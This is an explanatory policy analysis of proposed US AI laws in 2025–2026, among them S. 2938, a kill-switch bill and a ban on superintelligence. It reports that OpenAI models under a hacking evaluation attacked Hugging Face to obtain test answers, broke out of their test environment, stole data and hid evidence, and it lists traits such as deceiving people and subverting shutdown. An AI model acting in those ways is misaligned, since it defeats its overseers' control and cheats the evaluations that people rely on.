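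Some press coverage described the bill as stricter than it is. Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) said that companies could not deploy a model until it met "required safety criteria", and would pay fines for operating it without "government clearance". Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) wrote of "testing and approval before deployment". The bill contains no such criteria and provides for no clearance. The senators' press release, the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), more accurately described a duty to submit product information to the department before deployment.

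The bill does not define "participate" or set a deadline for the department to finish its tests. A Secretary who disliked a model could argue that participation lasts until the tests are over and then prolong them, or could keep requesting more material. A company that had supplied everything could go to court and might well win, but few companies would want to risk a penalty of a million dollars or more a day. Coyle (2025), in *Review*, found that the bill gives the department no real power to regulate, but that the duty to provide information and the penalty make it "a de facto regulatory scheme".

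Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, went further and called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", as Reason reported. That is too strong because the bill contains no veto, though the lack of a deadline for the tests gives Ball some support. Congress could remove most of the problem by limiting the tests to 90 days, the same limit the December 2024 bill set for its reviews. Hawley described the measure in 2026 as "pretty modest", according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026).

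### A release three months away

Suppose the bill has been law for a year. A developer finishes training a model using 3×10^26 operations on 1 January and plans to release it on 1 April. The developer has had duties under the bill since it prepared the training run, but it has no form to file or permission to request.

On 15 January the department asks for the code, weights, training data and an account of the training, and the developer supplies them. In March the testers find that the model can break into the control systems of a water plant. They report this and recommend safeguards. The developer can add the safeguards, postpone the release, or ignore the report and release the model on 1 April. The department can warn Congress and argue for stricter rules, but this bill does not let it forbid the release.

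If the developer instead refuses on 15 January to hand over the weights, it is barred from releasing the model, and by the end of March it owes at least $76 million in fines for the refusal alone. For comparison, *Frontier AI Regulation* estimated in 2023 that a training run at the threshold would cost about $100 million or more. The department's only firm power to keep a model off the market therefore applies to developers who won't cooperate.

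The bill is unclear about whether a developer that has cooperated can release its model if the tests are still running on 1 April. It does not expressly require the developer to wait, so a confident company might release the model. A cautious one would probably ask the department to confirm in writing that it had complied, although the bill does not require the department to provide this confirmation.

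Meanwhile the developer could start training a larger model on 2 January, using 1.5×10^27 operations, five times as many as the last run, without telling anyone. The department could ask for information about the new run if it learned of it, but could not delay it. The developer could also use the finished model inside the company during the tests, including for research on its successor. Even a long delay to the April release would slow development only through lost sales.

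### What remains of the 2023 framework

The bill takes up only part of the first item in the framework that the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal had published.

| Subject | Framework, 2023 | S. 2938, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those like GPT-4, and those for high-risk uses | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Authority | An independent oversight body | The Department of Energy |
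| Permission | A "licensing regime", with no stated power to refuse | None for a cooperating developer; licensing left to the plan for Congress |
| Testing | By the developer | By the government, with outside assessors where feasible |
| Inspection | Audits of companies seeking licenses | Code, data and weights on request |
| Risk management and data governance | Conditions of the license | Not required |
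| Incident reports | Required, with a public database | Not required |
| Conflict-of-interest rules for staff | "Strong" rules | None |
| Enforcement | The oversight body, private lawsuits and perhaps state attorneys general | Federal fines |
| Export controls, watermarks, public disclosure, protection of consumers and children | Included | None |

The bill improves on the framework where the framework was vaguest. It sets a numerical threshold and a minimum penalty, and it places the restriction on release, which clearly resolves Jon Ossoff's question about what would need a license. Government testers would also depend less on the companies' own accounts, a dependence that had worried Blumenthal in May 2023.

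The senators had moved some of the missing parts, such as liability and personal data, into other bills, but the omission of incident reporting is more serious. Daniel Ho of Stanford HAI, quoted in Biometric Update, said that "pre-deployment testing is important, but it is not enough", and urged lawmakers to add reports of harm after release. Biometric Update suggests that the department's annual updates to Congress partly fill this gap. The updates might reveal a trend, but they would come too late for officials who need to know within a week that a model has started causing harm.

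S. 2938 also omits the framework's conflict-of-interest rules, although it would give officials much more valuable information than the framework would. An official who had examined several companies' weights and training methods could then join a competitor. Federal ethics and trade-secret laws would restrict that official, but the bill adds no further safeguards against regulatory capture, which Hawley had once treated as the main reason to distrust an agency.

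### Superintelligence, loss of control and speed

The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or could easily be modified to have, all three of the following features. It can work autonomously for long periods toward broad objectives, it can match or exceed human performance "across most domains or tasks", and it can "potentially" change itself in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight". A system that only matched people could meet this definition, although most people use the word for AI far beyond human ability. Officials could also disagree about how to apply the words "potentially" and "plausibly".

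The program would help Congress judge whether AI might reach that level. If that seemed likely, the department would develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization". This clause attracted much of the criticism, but it only requires proposals and would not allow the Secretary to take over a company or stop a training run.

The act's definition of a loss of control is much broader than the ordinary meaning of the phrase. Any one of seven conditions is enough, and only the last mentions harm. One is that a system "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators", so a chatbot that answered in French after its operator had told it to use English would meet the definition. This breadth causes few problems in a program that collects data, because the testers can separate trivial cases from serious ones. If Congress later used the same list as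 grounds for refusing a license, no model would get one.

The bill does not cap the growth of compute or capability, set a ceiling on either, or require a minimum time between models. Its provisions could prepare the way for such limits, since continuous monitoring of hardware would show how fast training runs were growing, and the options for "preventing" superintelligence could include a ceiling. Biometric Update connected the monitoring clause with interest in compute-based "circuit breakers" for sudden jumps in capability, though the senators did not propose one.

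### Supporters and critics

MIRI had criticized the Romney framework for ignoring autonomous systems, but one of its analysts welcomed this bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). The bill would, in the analyst's view, give the government early knowledge of the most advanced systems, and it treated superintelligence as a real possibility. The analyst conceded that the bill would not by itself prevent superintelligence, but thought it would set a precedent for "imposing costs, even small ones, on AI development when necessary". The analyst also expected later benefits, including a staff able to test frontier models and a stronger American position in international negotiations.

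The same author said the plan for Congress should cover development abroad, and that developers should disclose information before training a model or using it internally. The bill does slightly more about training than this criticism suggests, because the department may request information from a developer that has only begun to prepare a training run. But the criticism mostly holds in practice, because a company can withhold the information until the department asks for it.

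In a statement published in MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said Congress needs "to get serious about federal oversight" if Silicon Valley is right that AI may surpass human intelligence. Reason replied that companies would spend time and money on compliance that they could otherwise use to keep America ahead. It also said Hawley exaggerated how soon AI would take people's jobs, which addresses one of his arguments for the bill but not the risks of weapons and loss of control.

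Marsha Blackburn later copied the evaluation program and the bar on deployment into her own draft. Her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* places them alongside product liability, rules for chatbots used by children and the repeal of Section 230, a combination closer to the 2023 framework than S. 2938 is. In April 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation raised more detailed objections in *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026). It objected that the program had no funding, had only 90 days to start and would duplicate the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests models by agreement with their developers. The foundation called this voluntary arrangement "a healthy equilibrium".

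The foundation's strongest objection is that a government copy of a model's weights would give thieves another place to steal them from. Weights can cost billions of dollars to produce, and the Department of Energy has a poor record of keeping intruders out. The foundation counts 159 successful intrusions between 2010 and 2014. Russian intelligence got into the department's business networks in 2020, and in July 2025 foreign hackers breached a plant in Kansas City that makes about 80 percent of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons.

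Congress could reduce that danger without giving up the tests. The Secretary may request the weights, but the bill doesn't require the department to keep them, so an amendment could have officials test each model on the developer's own computers. Coyle also worries that nothing in the bill stops the department from sharing what it receives or releasing it under the Freedom of Information Act. This concern is weaker, since that act already exempts trade secrets and classified material. The bill's lack of funding is a real defect, because without a budget the department might request everything from developers but do very little testing. The December 2024 bill authorized $50 million for a narrower task.

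Whether voluntary testing is enough depends on how much companies choose to disclose. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups told Senate leaders in a letter of 16 September that voluntary commitments to transparency "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for binding government safety standards and compulsory independent audits. S. 2938 would require an examination but would not set a standard that a model had to meet.

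### The September 2026 letter

In June 2026, LegisLetter's bill tracker, *S. 2938*, still listed the bill's September 2025 referral to committee as the latest action. Blackburn had joined as a cosponsor that March, according to PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that the models were trying to get the answers to the test. 葉 (2026) reports in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that about 1,200 agents had broken out of the test environment, tried to steal data and hidden evidence of their actions. In September several current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human existence.

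About a week after those warnings, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes their claim that "rogue AI agent swarms hacking into public websites and systems" had removed any lingering doubt about the danger. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they added. The attack on Hugging Face supports that claim well, because it happened during an evaluation the company was running on its own models.

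The attack is weaker evidence for S. 2938 in particular. OpenAI was using the models in its own tests, so the bill's ban on deployment would not have applied. The department could have requested information about the models and might have noticed that the test environment was weak, but only if it had known about the test and asked in time. The bill would not have required OpenAI to report the attack afterwards. Rules for training and internal use, which the MIRI analyst had found missing ten months earlier, would have come closer to preventing it.

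Republican leaders did not take up the request. House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that would run past the November elections, and President Trump dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a hoax. Another group of senators from both parties was already preparing its own safety bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*. On 29 September, Trump and Johnson met AI executives, who signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding".

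Hawley held a hearing on rogue AI agents the next day, in a Homeland Security subcommittee he chaired. He had also opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack and sent Altman 16 questions about it, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Altman declined to testify. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the Friday before. According to 葉, Hawley spoke at the hearing of attacks on the Commerce and Education Departments, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Australian government.

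Some witnesses asked for measures that go beyond S. 2938. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, recommended mandatory evaluations during development and internal use. 葉 reports that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wanted the government to slow the race to automate AI research by moving computing power away from it. Neither S. 2938 nor the 2023 framework contains any such direct limit on speed.

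Blumenthal used the hearing to urge support for S. 2938. Hawley focused on liability, the remedy he had preferred in May 2023. By 1 October, he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that their agents could hack.

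## Proposals before Congress in 2026

Hawley and Murphy's bill would hold companies responsible after an AI agent hacks someone. Other members of Congress proposed in 2026 to let the government act earlier, by shutting down a model, blocking its release or forbidding anyone to build it. None of these proposals had become law by early December, and some existed only as drafts.

| Proposal | Text | What it covers | Stage | Who decides | Sanction |
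|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieu–Moran bill, July | Introduced | Companies and models that a federal agency would specify | Emergencies, such as a loss of control | Department of Homeland Security | Fines of up to $20 million a day |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft, September | None published by mid-September | Models with the most advanced capabilities | Design and release | Federal government | Blocked release, which a company could challenge in court |
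| Sanders–Casar bill, September: permanent bans | Introduced | Superintelligence and systems with a "precursor" trait | Development, possession, funding and use | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce them | Up to 20 years in prison |
| Sanders–Casar bill: pause | Introduced | Systems trained with 10^25 or more operations | Development | The pause would end once the department was ready | Up to 20 years in prison |
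| Sanders–Casar bill: after the pause | Introduced | Companies that build or sell advanced AI | Before development and before release | The same department | Refusal of a charter or of approval |

### A power to block releases

The Senate proposal with the most influential backers had no public text. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating it with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the terms, which Reuters learned from two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. Under those terms, the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government should have. Reuters named Google,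 Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies whose models were advanced enough to be covered.

Sixteen months earlier, Cruz had asked Altman how harmful a "heavy-handed prior approval" process would be. A government power to block releases is compatible with Cruz's dislike of prior approval if developers may release a model unless the government objects, as under the December 2024 bill by Romney and his colleagues. That power would be almost the same as licensing if Congress also made developers submit each model for testing and wait for the results.

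The main dispute was over who would run those tests. Klobuchar said any agreement must make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz wrote that the three senators were working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. If the final bill covered only those risks, the government could not block a model for its hacking ability, even though the attack on Hugging Face had drawn attention to that danger.

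Court review protects a developer from an unreasonable official, but its effect depends on whether the block stays in force while the case is pending. If it does, a company could win after a year and find that its model is no longer competitive. If a judge suspends the block, the company could release the model at once, and a later ruling against it would be useless if the company had already published the weights.

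The draft would also create a duty of care that applies well before release, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft contains a broader duty to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users, according to her office's section-by-section summary. The strength of either duty would depend on who could sue over a breach. If only the government could sue, the duty would be another standard for a regulator to enforce, but if victims could, Blackburn's draft would include something like the right Hawley asked for in May 2023.

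Finally, the draft would override state AI laws. Cruz said in September that his committee might hold a markup, where members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. He had canceled one before the August recess to focus on child safety.

### Outside verification and disclosure

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote a discussion draft dated 2 June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026). Its first title covers the governance of frontier AI. By mid-September they were promoting a comprehensive bill called the Frontier Act, according to Solender.

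The June draft was closer to state law than to the licensing proposals of 2023. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists the draft's defined terms, several of which, including "large frontier developer", "frontier AI framework" and "critical safety incident", also appear in California's law on frontier models. The draft adds "independent verification organization" and "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". These terms suggest that outside bodies would check whether a developer had reduced its risks enough, much like the independent audits Altman had wanted. The scheme would go beyond an audit and amount to licensing by a private organization if a developer could not release a model without the verifier's approval.

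The draft also defines "material modification", which a law needs if developers are to repeat their checks after changing a model.

On 24 September, Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford, two from each party, proposed a lighter measure under which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). In May 2023 Coons had told Montgomery that existing regulators lacked money and legal powers. This bill would give one of them new legal powers, which is closer to IBM's approach than to Altman's.

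### Emergency shutdown

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July, about a week after Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the bill would mainly require companies with the most powerful models to have a way to shut them down, and to use it if the Department of Homeland Security ordered them to in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. The department could also order a company to limit a model without switching it off.

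A company without a working kill switch could be fined up to $2 million a day, and one that disobeyed an order up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion over a year. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, would decide which companies, models and incidents the bill covers, so the department would set the conditions for using its own power. This would let officials update the rules quickly, but it would also leave an agency to answer Jon Ossoff's 2023 question about what exactly a law should regulate.

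With shutdown orders, unlike licenses, a developer needs no permission to train or release a model, and the government acts only once something has gone wrong. Moran said that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should", so he clearly did not intend the bill to slow AI down. Like withdrawing a license, a shutdown order would not affect copies outside the developer's control, including any that the model had made of itself.

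The federal government had already taken two models off the market without such a law. In June, Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, and the Commerce Department placed export controls on that model and on Mythos 5. The controls barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month, so they had the same effect as suspending a license for a few weeks at most, although Anthropic had never needed a license.

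### The ban on superintelligence

Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, went much further. Sanders's office announced their plan on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. Sanders cited the Hugging Face attack in the announcement, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

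The bill would permanently ban two kinds of system. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes them as systems that outperform people in most domains or tasks, and systems that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's own summary, sets a lower threshold for the first kind. It includes any system that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system as good as most professionals at most work would meet the summary's definition but perhaps not the one Stan describes.

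Hawley and Blumenthal had used similar language in S. 2938, but only to define what the Department of Energy must study. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, whether a system matches or exceeds human abilities could determine whether someone goes to prison. The bill's ban is a capability ceiling, stricter than the ban in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, which named conditions for lifting it, and stricter than the voluntary limits that Altman and Brockman proposed in November 2026.

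### The precursor traits

A ban on superintelligence alone would apply very late, so the bill's sponsors added a second, lower threshold. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and a system that displays any one of them would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy, inside a company or outside it.

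The first trait is the ability "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions three others: deceiving humans, modifying its own functions, and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Reason magazine adds the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The news site Common Dreams reported that the bill would also prohibit systems that can subvert shutdown commands.

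The agency Altman proposed could have approved a model with a dangerous capability if the safeguards were good enough. This proposal would ban any model with such a capability, whatever its developer has done to contain it.

Reason's main objection is that the list already covers the leading models. When they announced the bill, the sponsors said that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. If the sponsors are right, the companies that have these models would be breaking the law on the day it took effect. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs, so he presumably did not mean to abolish the best existing models. But a ban on possession would abolish them unless developers could remove the listed traits.

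According to the sponsors' summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. That may be possible for some, such as detailed knowledge of pathogens. It would be much harder for AI research, because a model that is good at writing and testing software is also useful for building AI. Removing the ability to deceive would be harder still, since any chatbot that can write a convincing villain can also lie convincingly. A regulator would need a baseline, such as how often the model deceives people without being asked to, but the word "capacity" refers to what a model can do rather than how often it does it.

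The criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, as Reason notes. In general, people act recklessly when they know of a serious risk and ignore it. A developer often cannot tell before training whether a model will have a particular capability, but if its last model could hack into computers, it would know that a larger one might do so too. For the leading companies, the list would therefore work as a ban on training better models of the same kind.

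### The pause and the new department

The pause has a different trigger from the bans. It would stop work on "advanced" systems, which the sponsors define as those trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to Stan. This is the EU's threshold and a tenth of the one in Biden's executive order. The largest training run Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was about 50 times bigger. A run at the Sanders–Casar threshold would cost about $10 million at the price per operation that *Frontier AI Regulation* estimated in 2023. So the pause would apply to many companies that are far behind the frontier.

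The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Altman's objection to a fixed six-month pause does not apply to a pause with an end condition. But this pause would end when the department was ready, whether or not AI was safe. An administration could end it by staffing the department quickly and writing weak rules, and Congress could prolong it by refusing to fund enough staff.

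Once the pause ended, a company could build or sell such systems only with a charter from the department. This charter would serve as a license, available only for systems below both ceilings. According to Roll Call, companies would submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. The department would have more power than the licensing agency Altman proposed, and it would be at cabinet level, as Marcus had wanted. A board of experts would provide independent scientific advice.

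Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The sponsors also want the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence worldwide.

### No permitted rate of growth

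Sanders said in a statement that somebody racing toward a cliff should hit the brakes, not just ease up on the gas pedal. The provisions fit that description, since they allow the largest systems no growth during the pause. Afterward, a chartered company could grow as fast as the department approved its plans, until a model showed one of the six traits. The sponsors' summary and the accounts by Stan, Roll Call and Reason mention no yearly limit on growth in compute or capability.

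Suppose the pause lasted two years and a developer had already trained a model with 5×10^26 operations. If the developer kept buying chips at a rate that supported fivefold annual growth, it could propose a run of about 1.25×10^28 operations on the first day after the pause, 25 times larger than its last. A growth limit that let compute double each year would have held it to 2×10^27 operations over the same period, but would never have stopped its training. The department could refuse the 25-fold jump when it saw the plan, though it would have to decide for itself that large jumps were dangerous.

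In March, Sanders had proposed a less direct way to slow AI development. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would halt the construction of new data centers. American developers would eventually run short of computing power, but for a while they could still train larger models by running existing chips for longer or diverting them from paying customers. Axios noted that opposition to data centers had also united Sanders with Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

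### Support and objections

Several people who work at AI companies endorsed the ban. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thought superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind and spoke only for himself, thought the present path would most likely end in catastrophe. Their support is some evidence that the fear is sincere, because both would probably lose money if the bill passed, but it doesn't show that the bill is well drafted.

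Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the subject seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He had supported the Lieu–Moran bill in July. Casar acknowledged a different objection, that the United States should not pause without an international agreement. Blumenthal had made much the same point in 2023 when he worried about "a flat stop sign". The bill directs the new department to work with the State Department on such agreements, but the domestic pause would not depend on them.

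### Banning AI that builds better AI

Casar suggested a narrower measure in early November, when he posted "Ban RSI" on X. Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is the process in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. He told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on RSI would be "a really important priority" in the next Congress and might win some Republican votes. He wanted the ban to be temporary, lasting "until we have better control on the situation".

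The skinny bill had no text. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, but Reason found that the act uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it. Congress would have to specify how much help from AI the ban allows. A narrow ban could cover only systems that run the whole research process without people, while a very broad one could stop an engineer from asking a chatbot to fix a line of training code.

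The choice would determine how much the ban slowed AI progress. The day before Casar's post, METR published an estimate that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If that is right, the models would have been improving at less than one and a half times the earlier rate without AI, so a complete ban on AI in AI research might cut Anthropic's current pace by at least a quarter. A ban on fully autonomous research would cut it by less, at least until companies came to depend on such research.

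This would still not be a growth limit, because companies could make up the loss by hiring more people or buying more chips. The AI Futures Project's idea of letting companies use only older models for research is easier to define, since an inspector could check when a model finished training.

### What the states require

Three states have passed laws on frontier developers, and none requires a license. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois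 has a similar law that also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will be the first to require annual independent audits, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In substance, these laws impose registration and disclosure duties. An annual audit can find fault with a company, but it comes too late to stop the release of a model between audits.

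The preemption clause in the Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft matters more because state laws already require incident reports. If Congress overrode those laws and let officials block releases, but did not require incident reports, officials could know less than they do now about what happens after a model is released. Congress could avoid this by copying the reporting duties into the federal law, or by overriding only the state rules that conflict with it.

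### Prospects in December 2026

Any of these bills would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. In his September post calling the danger a hoax, Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". A week later, he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence "wins".

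Trump's tone softened slightly in the autumn. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's bad elements needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). He might accept the Lieu–Moran bill, which applies only in emergencies. The Sanders–Casar bill is the kind of regulation he rejects, and his June executive order had already ruled out licensing and preclearance.

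House Speaker Mike Johnson had said in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation". The midterm elections on 3 November could change control of the House but not the presidency, and Solender notes that most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Most bills will therefore need support from both parties, and several members seemed to be planning for this. Lieu had privately asked Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they regained the House, and Casar chose a narrower ban partly because Republicans might vote for it. Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, were founding a caucus for small AI businesses that would also work on a federal framework.

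Sanders kept pushing for the full ban. In a Senate speech in early December he called AI a national emergency, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026). Cappelletti had thought the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, where members had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after the New York law takes effect, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse. Sanders, Casar, Lieu and Moran would have to reintroduce their bills, as would Hawley and Blumenthal with S. 2938, and each bill would get a new number and start again in committee. The Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar negotiators can carry an unintroduced draft into the new Congress without losing any formal progress.
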